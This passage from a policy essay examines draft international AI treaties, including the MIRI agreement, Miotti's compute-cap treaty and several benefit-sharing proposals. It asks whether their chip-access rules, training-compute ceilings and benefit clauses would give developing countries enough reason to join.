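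A two-country council has the advantage of speed, because the United States and China could start without waiting for 190 others. The United States has also voted against the UN's Scientific Panel and might never accept a body where developing countries hold a majority. Some of what makes the book's treaty more attractive to the G77 makes it less attractive to the United States, which has the most to give up.

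### Countries that stay outside

Article I of both texts reserves ownership of powerful AI hardware for Parties. Non-Parties are denied this access "for the safety of the Parties" and of all life on Earth. Sales of AI chips to non-Parties would face a presumption of denial.

The rules also cover ordinary electronics. Members could sell outsiders other advanced chips only with authorisation and tracking, and the drafts define "advanced" as anything made with 28-nanometre technology or better. That includes the processors in nearly all recent smartphones and laptops. Officials would presumably approve most of these sales, but a country outside the treaty would depend on their approval for its phones.

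Scher and colleagues say in their notes that the agreement does not by itself stop countries outside it from using monitored chips over the internet. Members could later ban this too, and even cut those countries off from AI models offered as online services. MIRI also suggests that members ban imports of AI services developed in countries outside the agreement. Under such a ban, a start-up in Lagos could lose its European customers if Nigeria's parliament had not ratified the agreement.

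Members could also enforce the limits on training against countries that do not join. Both texts presume that anyone who trains above the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Members could respond with sanctions, then with sabotage or seizure of equipment, and as a last resort with military force. Because a treaty binds only its members, the drafters rely on the right of self-defence to justify action against outsiders, but many governments would dispute that a large language model amounts to an attack.

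Because of these penalties, access to chips would not be a new benefit for every country that joined. Ethiopia can already buy a small number of chips if it has the money. If the coalition barred outsiders from buying them and then offered Ethiopia the same chips for joining, Ethiopia would be no better off than it is today. Sudan, which American controls already shut out, could gain a great deal if the presumption of approval worked as written.

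### Safety as the main benefit

The drafters consider chips and training secondary to the treaty's main benefit, which is keeping people alive. Scher and colleagues write that many experts see about a 10 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction. They cite a 2023 survey of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent of whom saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

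The agreement's value to a developing country depends heavily on how much it would reduce the risk of human extinction. Ethiopia has about 130 million people, so a reduction of one percentage point would save an expected 1.3 million lives there, far more than any AI training programme could. If the reduction were one in a million, the figure would be 130, and the government might do better to spend its effort on clinics. The G77's members have not jointly said which estimate they find more plausible.

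In *The Coalition* (2025), MIRI compares the countries that would join the agreement to wartime allies, such as the Western powers and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, or the Chinese Nationalists and Communists who suspended their civil war to fight Japan. These allies shared an enemy, so they did not need development aid as a reason to cooperate. MIRI concedes that states would forgo many expected benefits of AI for a while, with a real effect on economic growth, and that the danger from AI is less clear than an invading army.

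Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China together could get nearly all other states to join, including reluctant ones, through a better understanding of the danger, benefits such as access to infrastructure and, if necessary, economic sanctions. That forecast is believable for countries that depend on trade with both powers. But a government that joins under the threat of sanctions has less reason to enforce the rules at home than one that was persuaded.

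Another weakness of safety as an incentive to join is that nobody can withhold it from countries that don't sign. If the United States and China stop building more powerful systems, people in Chad are safer whether or not Chad has signed. A government that cared only about preventing extinction might therefore let others pay for inspectors.

Small countries have some bargaining power for the same reason. According to MIRI, every state outside the agreement adds to the cost of monitoring and could become a refuge for secret projects or for researchers who leave member countries. The coalition would therefore want Chad to join even though it has no frontier laboratory. A group of such countries could ask for a computing centre or paid regulators in return for their signatures. The drafts make them no opening offer, but they explain why the coalition might agree to such a request.

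### Objections from developing countries

Pakistan's warning about gatekeeping applies to both drafts, because American and Chinese companies could keep running models trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP, while an Indian company could not train its first such model. In a seminar talk on the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, the speaker described the Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly, as letting the nuclear states keep their weapons while trying to stop everyone else from getting them.

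The comparison is only partly fair to the drafters. Their texts would also forbid the United States and China to build superintelligence, and those two countries' companies would lose the most business. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. A halt would also stop the leaders from moving further ahead, which might help poorer countries more than any of the benefit clauses. Poorer countries could spend years spreading existing systems, such as India's AI screening for eye disease, without falling further behind. Those systems would improve more slowly, however, and better ones might be most valuable where doctors and teachers are scarce.

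The freeze on hardware is harder to defend from developing countries' point of view. Under the MIRI agreement, the council could cap the world's yearly production of AI chips at a level that replaces old ones and allows "modest expansion". The agreement does not reserve any of that expansion for countries that have almost no chips now. If the cap raised prices, buyers in rich countries would outbid those in poor ones. A country that wanted to make its own chips would need the council's unanimous approval for each transfer of manufacturing equipment.

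The MIRI agreement could also add to developing countries' worries about losing access. Its list of possible verification methods includes remote controls that let the council disable chips if it cannot verify compliance, and both drafts require members to power down hardware whenever inspectors cannot be sure how its owners are using it. A tax office or hospital that relied on the national centre might then lose its systems because the inspectors' methods were inadequate, even if nobody had broken a rule. Neither article provides compensation or an exception for essential services.

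The thresholds could also change. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change them immediately for 30 days, after which the council would decide. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If progress continued at that rate despite the research ban, and officials lowered the post-training ceiling to match, the ceiling would drop from 10²³ to about 1.1 × 10²² FLOP in two years, making the ministry's 100-billion-token project illegal. Scher and colleagues also say officials might have to lower the limit for unmonitored clusters from 16 H100s to eight.

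Even the promise to preserve existing AI depends on when governments sign. The authors write that if developers have already trained a model that is dangerous to run, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models. In August 2025, the authors did not think existing models were clearly capable enough to require this. Models have become much more powerful since then, so a treaty signed now might have to restrict some systems that developing countries already use, including open models they have downloaded.

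A member disappointed with the bargain could leave after 12 months' notice. Before leaving, it would have to send every cluster above the limit abroad to a custodian approved by the treaty's authorities, or make the chips permanently unusable. This would apply to chips the country had bought with its own money, and the government would still have to repay any loan it had taken out for them.

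## Benefit clauses in other draft treaties and proposals

Researchers have been proposing international agreements on AI since at least 2023. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) points out that many international initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. Some of the firmer agreements researchers have proposed in response include benefit sharing. Most of these proposals are outlines or policy papers without treaty language. One from 2023 has a full set of articles but covers benefits in a single sentence.

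### The 2023 treaty to cap compute

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Miotti and Akash Wasil, is a draft treaty that governments could sign as written. Members would ban AI systems developed with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the same ceiling MIRI chose two years later, and regulate those above 10²¹. The draft is stricter than MIRI's texts because it bans the "deployment, transfer, possession and use" of such systems as well as their development. It has no exception for existing models.

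This would hit countries that rely on open models. Alibaba used about 18 trillion tokens of text to train the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model behind the Emirates' K2 Think. By the same rule of thumb as for the ministry's language model, that gives:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Ethiopia could keep this model under MIRI's drafts but would have to delete it under Miotti's treaty. It could switch to an older model such as the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2, which took roughly 8 × 10²² FLOP to train. That is still above the lower threshold, so a ministry using it would have to show that it followed safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. The draft treaty's definitions may weaken some of these restrictions, since they count only 32-bit operations and developers do most training with numbers that have fewer bits.

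In return, under Article VII each member "undertakes to collaborate in good-faith for the establishment of effective measures" to distribute AI's potential benefits globally. In a treaty, "undertakes" is binding, about as strong as "shall". But members have to collaborate only on establishing measures, and none has to provide chips, training or money. The article doesn't specify who would fund or run the measures. Because the benefits are to be distributed globally, a country such as Chad would have the same claim to them whether or not it joined.

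The wording is closer to Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which members promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, than to Article IV, which promises peaceful nuclear technology. A promise of good faith is hard to enforce. The Marshall Islands sued Britain under Article VI in 2014, but the International Court of Justice dismissed the case in 2016 without deciding whether Britain had negotiated in good faith. The court found that the two countries had no legal dispute when the case began. Miotti's treaty gives members no right to go to court. They would settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful method they agreed on.

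A disappointed member could also complain at the yearly conference in Geneva, which would review whether the treaty's provisions "are being realized". Or it could leave the treaty on six months' notice if it declared that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk.

The largest benefit would come later, if at all. The treaty commits members to negotiate over an international agency. This agency would study how to control very powerful AI and could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence of safety. Beyond the general promise in Article VII, the treaty would not then require the agency or its members to share the resulting systems on any particular terms.

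### A framework convention that leaves benefits for later

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) gives benefits a more prominent place. This discussion paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, outlines a treaty without drafting its articles. The first of the treaty's three objectives is to realise and share AI's global benefits.

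*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* explains that under a framework convention, governments first agree on aims and procedures, leaving many obligations vague, and then specify those obligations in separate agreements called protocols. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest three possible protocols on benefits. One would widen access to safe AI tools and skills. Another would use AI to produce things that markets undersupply, such as vaccines and green technology, and the third would share the income from AI. Their paper mostly uses "could" and "should", and it does not specify who would pay or how much.

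They want governments to negotiate the safety protocol early. They argue that the possible harm is severe and may come soon, and that countries will agree more easily on avoiding catastrophe than on other subjects. They add that governments can work on several goals at once, so safety need not take precedence over the rest.

This order is risky for developing countries because states would sign each protocol separately. The United States could join the safety protocol and never sign the one on income. By then, Kenya and Brazil would have accepted the limits and lost much of their bargaining power. Cass-Beggs and colleagues themselves observe that countries are more likely to agree to redistribute, and to keep that promise, if they commit before the gains arrive. That is a good reason to negotiate the two protocols together.

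The safety protocol would also have some benefits. It sorts AI into four tiers. Systems with negligible global risk would need no common rules, and developers of somewhat riskier ones would need a licence. Only an international laboratory could build and run third-tier systems, for purposes that a political council approved. Fourth-tier systems would be banned until adequate safety methods existed. In countries without a qualified body, an international agency would carry out licensing and audits. A Ghanaian company, for example, could get a licence to sell abroad without its government first having to build a testing institute. The laboratory would also supply AI for "global benefits", though the paper leaves members' shares and the rules for using it to later talks.

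Cass-Beggs and colleagues list incentives for states to join as an unsolved problem. The ozone treaties are one model. Governments adopted a framework convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol two years later, then added a fund in 1990 through which richer members pay poorer ones to replace harmful chemicals. A developing country that cannot comply because it has not received the money or technology may notify the secretariat. The other members must then consider the case before they can start non-compliance proceedings. Neither Miotti's treaty nor the CIGI outline links a country's duties to the support it receives in this way.

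Two proposals from 2026 continue the idea of a common framework. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* recommends a single framework instrument with annexes for governments to negotiate, partly because AI's benefits may remain unequally distributed. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* gives more detail on funding. It proposes AI development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks, modeled on the Global Environment Facility, which finances environmental projects in developing countries. It also calls for countries to promote "controlled" flows of computing power, algorithms and data across borders, though whoever controlled these flows could refuse a transfer.

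### The Oxford framework

In December 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, published a framework that makes restraint part of the definition of benefit sharing. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, define the term as fair distribution of AI's gains, and fair access to its opportunities, "under conditions of safety". Their proposal is a policy framework and has no treaty text. It has three pillars:

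- redistribution of the economic gains from AI
- technology transfer and capacity building
- non-proliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading

The framework puts non-proliferation beside the two kinds of help, which makes the bargain explicit. A country that received an advanced model, for instance, might have to prevent others from copying it. The framework also sets out what countries need before they can use the benefits. Such preparation is sensible, but if donors made it a condition for receiving help, the countries in tier 0 of the UN's needs assessment would be the last to qualify.

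The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) turned some of these ideas into recommendations for the February 2026 summit in New Delhi. ("Global Majority" is another name for the Global South.) It proposed that the summit's final declaration include a clause on public AI infrastructure. Signatories would commit to open-weight models, culturally representative data sets and responsible licences. India's public supercomputers could host the first hub, which would give partner countries computing credits and train their officials. The summit's only outcome on access was the voluntary Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI.

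Another recommendation is to create patent pools. Drug companies license their patents to a pool, which licenses other manufacturers to make cheap versions of their drugs for poorer countries. A pool for AI could let a start-up in Dhaka use patented training methods without negotiating with each owner. It would help less with closed models, whose most valuable parts are secret rather than patented.

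In an earlier paper, *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025), two of the framework's contributors, Wiaterek and Snoeij, place benefit sharing within existing imbalances of power and say that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences who gets what. An offer is therefore likely to reflect the giver's interests as well as the recipient's needs.

### ICT4Peace's bargain

*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) makes access a condition for any binding agreement on AI. The proposal, which the Geneva-based ICT4Peace Foundation published in July, contains no treaty text. It follows the model of banking regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on shared standards for the banks whose failure would endanger the whole system and left most other regulation to each country.

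For AI, a binding core would cover loss of human control and misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. Cooperation on testing and incident reports would be voluntary. Governments would decide everything else for themselves, including industrial policy, so the G77 would keep most of the policy space it asks for.

The core would apply only to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP that had shown abilities well beyond those of earlier systems. That threshold is 100 to 1,000 times the ceiling in Miotti's treaty. A 200-chip national centre would need about 40 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so almost no developing country would give up anything it could otherwise do soon. A threshold this high could miss dangerous models as developers learn to get more from each operation, and Stauffacher accepts that it would need regular review.

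Countries would get access through support for adapting open models, regional computing centres, and open foundation models that public money keeps up to date. Stauffacher's example of such a model is Apertus, for which two Swiss universities published the weights, the data and the training method. Development banks and donor governments should pay for this access, partly through the next funding rounds of the World Bank's arm for the poorest countries, and should finance electricity, connections, computing and skills together.

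Given the disappointments of the nuclear bargain, Stauffacher concludes that access must be "real, funded, and early". But the paper leaves unclear whether access would be binding. Risk obligations and access commitments are supposed to form a single bargain, yet access is outside the binding core, which Stauffacher wants governments to resist widening. If access stays voluntary, members will take on binding duties without guaranteed benefits, much as they do under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. One remedy would be to delay the treaty's entry into force until donors had paid a stated sum into a fund.

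The choice of forum is another difficulty. Stauffacher wants governments to agree on the bargain in the Global Dialogue and wants the Scientific Panel to review the threshold. The two bodies' current mandates hardly cover these tasks, so the General Assembly would probably have to expand both.

The core builds on the Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks, which ICT4Peace and three partners launched on 6 July 2026. At the launch, Greminger (2026) called it "a rather light form of regulation" and listed its elements as shared definitions, minimum safeguards and collective responses. The list did not include benefits for participants, so the access side of the bargain is largely ICT4Peace's addition.

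| | Miotti | Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Stauffacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Draft treaty | Outline without articles | Recommendations for a summit | Policy paper |
| Main verb | "Undertakes" | "Should", "could" | "Should" | "Should" |
| What is on offer | Work on measures to spread benefits | Access, public goods and shared income, in later protocols | Open models, data, computing credits, patent pools | Help with open models, regional computing |
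| Who pays | Not stated | Possibly AI companies, through taxes or donated profits | India could supply the first hub | Development banks and donors |
| Who qualifies | Everyone | Left to each protocol | Partner countries | Developing countries |
| Who decides | Not stated | Conference of members, with a council for safety | Governments at the summit | Governments in the Global Dialogue |
| If nothing arrives | Negotiation, or withdrawal | Dispute procedures still to be written | No remedy | No remedy |

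*Treaty-Following AI*, a legal study of how AI agents might obey treaties, identifies the continued enforcement of early benefit-sharing promises as a hurdle for any agreement on advanced AI. A government can confirm within weeks that a rival has closed a data centre, but small cuts in each budget could weaken even a well-drafted promise of a ten-year training programme.

### Types of benefit

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) sorts benefits into resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. Draft treaties and proposals also offer shared research and a vote.

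| Benefit | Example | What the recipient controls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | AI development funds | Spending, within the donor's rules | Donors can stop paying |
| Training | Courses for officials and engineers | The skills of those who stay | Graduates may emigrate |
| Use of models | A subsidised online service | Its own data and applications | The supplier can end it |
| Hardware | A regional computing centre | The machines, or a share of their time | Needs power, staff and replacement chips |
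| Shared research | A joint laboratory | Whatever results the rules release | Large contributors may set the agenda |
| A vote | A seat on a council | A say in limits and spending | Brings no resources by itself |

Money is the most flexible benefit, but some schemes would pay nothing for years. Cass-Beggs and colleagues mention the Windfall Clause, a proposal that AI companies promise to donate their profits above a very high level, for example one per cent of the world's economic output. World output is more than $110 trillion a year, so at that threshold a company would owe nothing until its annual profits passed $1.1 trillion, which no company has come close to earning. GovAI, the research centre that published the report by Dennis and colleagues, also describes an "AI Growth Bond", under which a fund would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. That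 could pay out sooner, but someone would first have to pay for the shares.

Training loses much of its value to a country when graduates leave. Dennis and colleagues cite a finding that only about a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India were still there in 2022. Research grants that people can hold only at an institution in their home country would do more to keep them there than additional courses would.

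Using an AI model costs much less than building one, but it can still be unaffordable. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. The yearly total of $240 was at least a fifth of average yearly income in the poorest countries. Companies could charge less there, as drug makers sometimes do, or governments could subsidise the price. Between January 2020 and September 2023 the United States' export bank approved nearly $8 million to help other countries buy American AI, enough to help only a few buyers.

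Dennis and colleagues treat compute, data, talent and knowledge of training methods as interdependent, because hardware is of little use without the other three. They consider building and operating data centres, or packaging chips, more realistic opportunities for developing economies than manufacturing chips.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation of the 1960s, in which countries that invested more had more votes. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* names nine founding members, none of which belongs to the G77: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea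 and Germany. Intelsat charged every user the same rate for the same service, so countries with little influence could still benefit, but they had little part in deciding what the satellites were for.

Some proposals rely more on penalties than on rewards. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition that would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them.

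### Why drafters prefer access to transfer

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies train a frontier model together, and describes two ways to share it. In the first, users in every participating country would reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to a central computer. In the second, the project would give a copy of the model to a licensed organisation in each country, which could adapt it and run its own API.

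If the project admitted Kenya and gave it central access, a hospital in Nairobi could start using the model within days, and the project would correct any fault once for everybody. The project could also refuse certain requests or cut Kenya off. With a licensed copy, a Kenyan laboratory could adapt the model to Swahili medical records and keep serving the hospital during a dispute. But the laboratory would need enough chips to run the model, and probably protection against foreign spies as strong as the original project's.

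Drafters fear that if powerful models or large amounts of compute spread widely, someone will misuse them and nobody will be able to take them back. By contrast, a provider can grant, adjust or withdraw access, which Dennis and colleagues count among the advantages of cloud computing. Access would also give a treaty's organisers a convenient way to enforce its limits, because they could suspend a member that broke them.

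Commercial interests also favor access, since a company that sells it gains customers and keeps its model. Access may also encourage racing less than technology transfer does. According to Dennis and colleagues, a country with reliable access to useful products has less reason to build its own frontier system, while one that receives the underlying technology may get close enough to the leaders to try to overtake them. This applies to perhaps a dozen countries, and a donation of a few hundred chips would not lead a country like Malawi to join a race for frontier AI.

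Providing access to advanced AI may still be a poor use of aid. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) doubts that an international body providing this access could compete with other ways of helping poor communities, given the obstacles that keep societies from benefiting from the technology. For example, a clinic with four hours of electricity a day would probably gain more from solar panels than from access to advanced AI.

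The reason for offering benefits also affects how much each country would receive. *Sharing the AI Windfall* describes "Chips for Peace", in which a coalition, probably led by the United States, would offer benefits that "compensate for the burdens associated with regulation". On that principle, Brazil could claim a good deal because it has an AI industry to regulate, while Chad could claim almost nothing. A fund based on need would instead give more to Chad than to Brazil.

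### The case for local capability

Those who want local capability worry about this power to withdraw access. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefit sharing to press weaker ones to adopt policies against their interests. A treaty body that can suspend a member for secret training runs might also suspend it over an unrelated dispute if a few large states controlled the vote.

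Dependence on data centres abroad also carries physical risks. Stauffacher reports that attacks on large data centres in the Gulf in 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict. Domestic data centres could also be attacked, but a country that spread its services over several sites, including some it controlled, would be less exposed to other countries' wars.

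The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that states must currently choose between relying on foreign AI systems, which may leave them open to coercion, and falling behind. It proposes that "bridge powers" pool their computing power, data and specialists to develop competitive frontier models together. This may be feasible for mid-sized economies, but the poorest countries would have little to contribute and could end up depending on French or South Korean systems instead of American ones.

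Much of what developing countries want from local capability raises few security concerns. A ministry can adapt a small open model for crop advice in Wolof without frontier weights, and Stauffacher says such adaptation delivers most of the value for development at a fraction of the cost. The most capable models are harder to agree on, because the G77 includes them in its request for access to foundation models but drafters least want to hand them over.

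Stronger guarantees could narrow the disagreement. *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, 2026) asks the G7 for "enforceable guarantees" of safe and durable access to compute, data, models and platforms. A treaty could, for example, require suppliers to give two years' notice before withdrawing a model from public services, so that a hospital would have time to switch systems. It could also let an independent panel decide whether a suspension was justified. The supplier's home government would have to enforce the panel's decisions, even against its own companies and foreign policy.

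## Whether the draft clauses meet the demands

Guarantees of that kind would require a treaty, and none of the published drafts contains such a guarantee. The table compares the G77's demands with the two General Assembly texts that governments have adopted and with the draft treaties and proposals. "Duty" means a text would bind someone to act if states ratified it. "Encouragement" covers appeals, voluntary schemes and recommendations.

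| G77 demand | Resolution 78/311 | Compact | MIRI agreement | Book's treaty | Miotti's treaty | Cass-Beggs and Stauffacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent capacity building | Encouragement | Encouragement | Absent | Encouragement | Absent | Encouragement |
| Financing | Encouragement | Encouragement | Absent | Encouragement | Absent | Encouragement |
| Technology transfer | Encouragement | Encouragement, for open models | Absent | Absent | Absent | Encouragement |
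| Computing power | Absent | Encouragement | Duty to presume approval of chip sales | Duty to presume approval of chip sales | Absent | Encouragement |
| Foundation models | Absent | Encouragement, for open models | Absent | Absent | Absent | Encouragement |
| A seat where members make rules | Absent | Encouragement | Duty, without a council vote | Duty, with a vote | Duty, at a yearly conference | Encouragement |

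The General Assembly cannot oblige states to share technology, so its two texts contain no duties. A treaty could, but the specific duties in these drafts cover only permission to buy chips and a place at meetings. No draft obliges anyone to provide money, training or technology. The non-binding Compact covers all six rows of the table, while the MIRI agreement covers two. Miotti's treaty also obliges members to work on measures for distributing AI's benefits, but this duty fits no row because it doesn't name a particular benefit.

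The table leaves out policy space, which other countries respect by not interfering. The two General Assembly texts do not restrict it, but every draft would restrict it to some extent, and Stauffacher's proposal would do so the least.

### Access to AI and the capacity to build it

Barbados's Prime Minister Mia Mottley said at the AI safety summit in Bridgetown in November 2026 that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The MIRI texts treat these three activities very differently.

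The draft clauses do most to protect the continued use of AI models. Under them, a hospital in Bridgetown could keep running the models it has. However, UNIN's summary of the Scientific Panel's November brief notes that access alone does not ensure that patients benefit.

Article XIII of the MIRI agreement would move some testing to the treaty's own officials, who would evaluate newly trained models and "may" give members a summary of the results. A regulator in Accra could read the summary but would learn little about how to run such a test. Many governments also lack the staff to act on a bad result. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said before the Bridgetown summit that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams, which deal with events such as cybersecurity breaches, and low-income countries have six. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks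 outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that he took the figures from the World Bank's latest development report.

Both texts aim to limit AI building, and the training ceilings are only part of this. The MIRI agreement also forbids members to assist prohibited research, including by funding, teaching or publishing it. Officials could classify a much cheaper way of training general-purpose models as prohibited, and a professor in Bangalore who found one could then not teach it to students from Dhaka. The clause would therefore block some of the know-how that the G77 wants countries to share.

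### Money, deadlines and votes

The MIRI agreement sets deadlines for most of a member's obligations but for none of the benefits. A government that another member suspects of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Any member may raise a concern about how the agreement is working, so Brazil could complain if officials delayed its chip order, but not about a lack of training, because no article provides for it.

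Scher and colleagues modelled the preamble of the MIRI agreement on that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which says that the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology should be available to all parties. Article IV of that treaty makes this a commitment, but the MIRI agreement has no equivalent article. A disappointed member's best chance to object would be the review conference, held every three years to assess whether the agreement was fulfilling the purposes in its preamble, which include preserving access to AI's benefits. The conference could criticise the council, but only the council could amend the text.

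Of the two MIRI texts, only the treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would give small states a vote on the budget. They would have to attend meetings to use it, which some may struggle to afford, since the G77 already seeks travel support for a two-day UN meeting.

### A government's choice as an inequality

A government deciding whether to join can compare what it would gain inside the treaty with what it could get outside:

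S + pB − C > O

- S is the safety that its own membership adds.
- B is the value of the promised benefits, and p is the share it expects to arrive, between 0 and 1.
- C is the cost of restraint, including inspections and projects it has to give up.
- O is what it could get only by staying outside.

S is easy to overstate because it excludes the safety that even non-members would get from a halt by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused, without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. A country that might host that developer therefore adds more safety by joining than Malawi does.

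The discount p should be well below 1 even where a treaty creates a duty to pay. The Paris Agreement obliges developed countries to provide climate finance, but at the UN climate conference in Antalya in November 2026, the G77 still complained of the "insufficiency, inaccessibility and very low availability" of this finance (Raman, 2026, *Climate Finance Work Programme must focus on implementing article 9.1*).

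Outside offers should also count for less than their face value. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026) finds that cooperation among developing countries has had uneven results, partly because it often depended on sustained financing. O excludes anything a country could keep after joining, such as a downloaded Chinese model. Sanctions on non-members reduce O and could make it negative.

One calculation cannot represent all developing countries. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) describes how the concentration of infrastructure, capital and models widens the differences among these countries, and treats Pacific and Caribbean island states as examples of a distinct type. The two countries below are at opposite ends of the range. All the numbers are invented, in millions of dollars a year, and only illustrate how the terms interact.

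| | No large training plans | National AI programme |
|---|---|---|
| Safety added by joining (S) | 5 | 100 |
| Promised benefits (B) | 20 | 150 |
| Share expected to arrive (p) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cost of restraint (C) | 4 | 400 |
| Value of staying outside (O) | 6 | 50 |
| S + pB − C | 11 | −225 |
| Decision | Join | Stay outside |

The first country joins because 11 is more than 6, and it would still join at any p above 0.25. But this assumes the treaty promises it benefits of 20, which is generous by the standards of the drafts. If the treaty offered only 2, the left side would drop to 5 + 1 − 4 = 2, and the country would stay outside. If members then stopped selling it chips and O fell from 6 to 1, it would join, since 2 is more than 1. It would be signing to escape a penalty, and on these figures it would be worse off than before the treaty existed.

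Benefits at this level hardly affect the second country's decision. Even if every promised dollar arrived, the left side would be −150. If half arrived, the promise would have to exceed $700 million a year for the country to join. Loosening the limit would have more effect. If members raised the ceiling to the 10²⁶ FLOP that Stauffacher suggests, the cost of restraint might fall from 400 to 40, and the left side would rise to 135. A looser limit would also protect people less, but if that lowered S to 20, the country would still narrowly join, with 55 against 50.

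A government's view of the danger could also decide whether it joins. If it thought the halt would hold only with its own restraint, it might put S at 500 and join on the original terms. The length of the halt is a reason not to join, because Scher and colleagues expect that it could last for decades, and a programme that can survive a three-year wait may not survive a twenty-year one.

More money for training would win over only the first country, and a higher ceiling would win over only the second. The G77 would have to bargain for both measures at once, which it has not done in any of its statements so far.

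### The case that developing countries would get too little

On funding, critics can object that members would accept binding limits in return for only voluntary help under the book's treaty, and for less than that under the MIRI agreement. The drafters can reply that the G77 also asked governments for "voluntary financing options" in its July statement. That reply works only while everything is voluntary, because a country that accepts inspectors and a legal ceiling has reason to want the help it gets in return to be legally binding too.

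None of the drafts with treaty articles creates a duty to transfer technology, even harmless items such as a course in model testing, a Hausa language dataset or a rack of monitored chips. This omission is easier to defend for frontier models, which the drafters withhold for security reasons, than for everything else.

A third argument is the worry behind Pakistan's warning, that a treaty would fix today's ranking of countries. The forum essay *The perpetual technological cage* makes the related argument that everyone would share the risks of superintelligence, while the benefits would go mainly to the United States or China, and the winner would stop others from following, as the first nuclear powers did. But the essay opposes the race, and its argument weakens the case against a treaty as much as it supports it. If the winner would block other countries anyway, a developing country has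 to compare a ranking frozen by treaty with one frozen by the winner, and the treaty would leave it less far behind.

This comparison helps Chad more than India. Chad has no realistic prospect of overtaking anyone, so it would lose little rank under a halt. India might close part of the gap in ten years of open competition, and a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would take that chance away. India's complaint is strong unless the leaders also give up something India can see, such as the use of their largest existing models.

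Developing countries' complaint that they have little say applies to the MIRI agreement but mostly not to the book's treaty. The South Centre argues that a handful of large economies cannot decide AI governance alone, and the MIRI agreement's council, which starts with only two, is a clear example of what it objects to.

### The case that they would get enough

Supporters of the drafts reply first that few developing countries come anywhere near the limits. This is true of what most of them do now, but much less true of what they could afford. At 40 per cent of its top speed, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes roughly 700,000 chip-hours. The table shows what each limit costs to reach at the rental price assumed earlier, $2.50 an hour.

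| Limit | Computation | Rented chips |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold in both MIRI texts | 10²² FLOP | $17,500 |
| Ceiling on further training of existing models | 10²³ FLOP | $175,000 |
| Ceiling on new models | 10²⁴ FLOP | $1.75 million |
| Lower end of Stauffacher's threshold | 10²⁶ FLOP | $175 million |

A university with a modest grant could reach the ceiling on further training. Ghana or Bangladesh could pay for a training run at the main ceiling from a small ministry's budget, if it had the engineers. The reply therefore holds for Stauffacher's proposal but not for the MIRI texts, whose limits would affect middle-income countries as soon as they had the skills the G77 is asking for.

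Supporters also point out that existing AI would remain available, at least under the MIRI texts. That would benefit anyone who already uses it, but if development stopped today, AI would still work well for English speakers and poorly for many speakers of smaller languages. Engineers could correct part of this gap within the limits, but the work would need funding.

The most serious argument for the drafts is that developing countries would suffer from a catastrophe they did nothing to cause. *Will AI resilience protect developing nations*, a forum post, lists reasons to expect many of them to suffer badly. Armed groups could adapt AI to fight or to attack poorly defended infrastructure, and governments with few technical staff would struggle to foresee an attack or repair the damage. Gill made a similar point before Bridgetown, saying that a couple of countries develop the models but the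 risk can travel anywhere.

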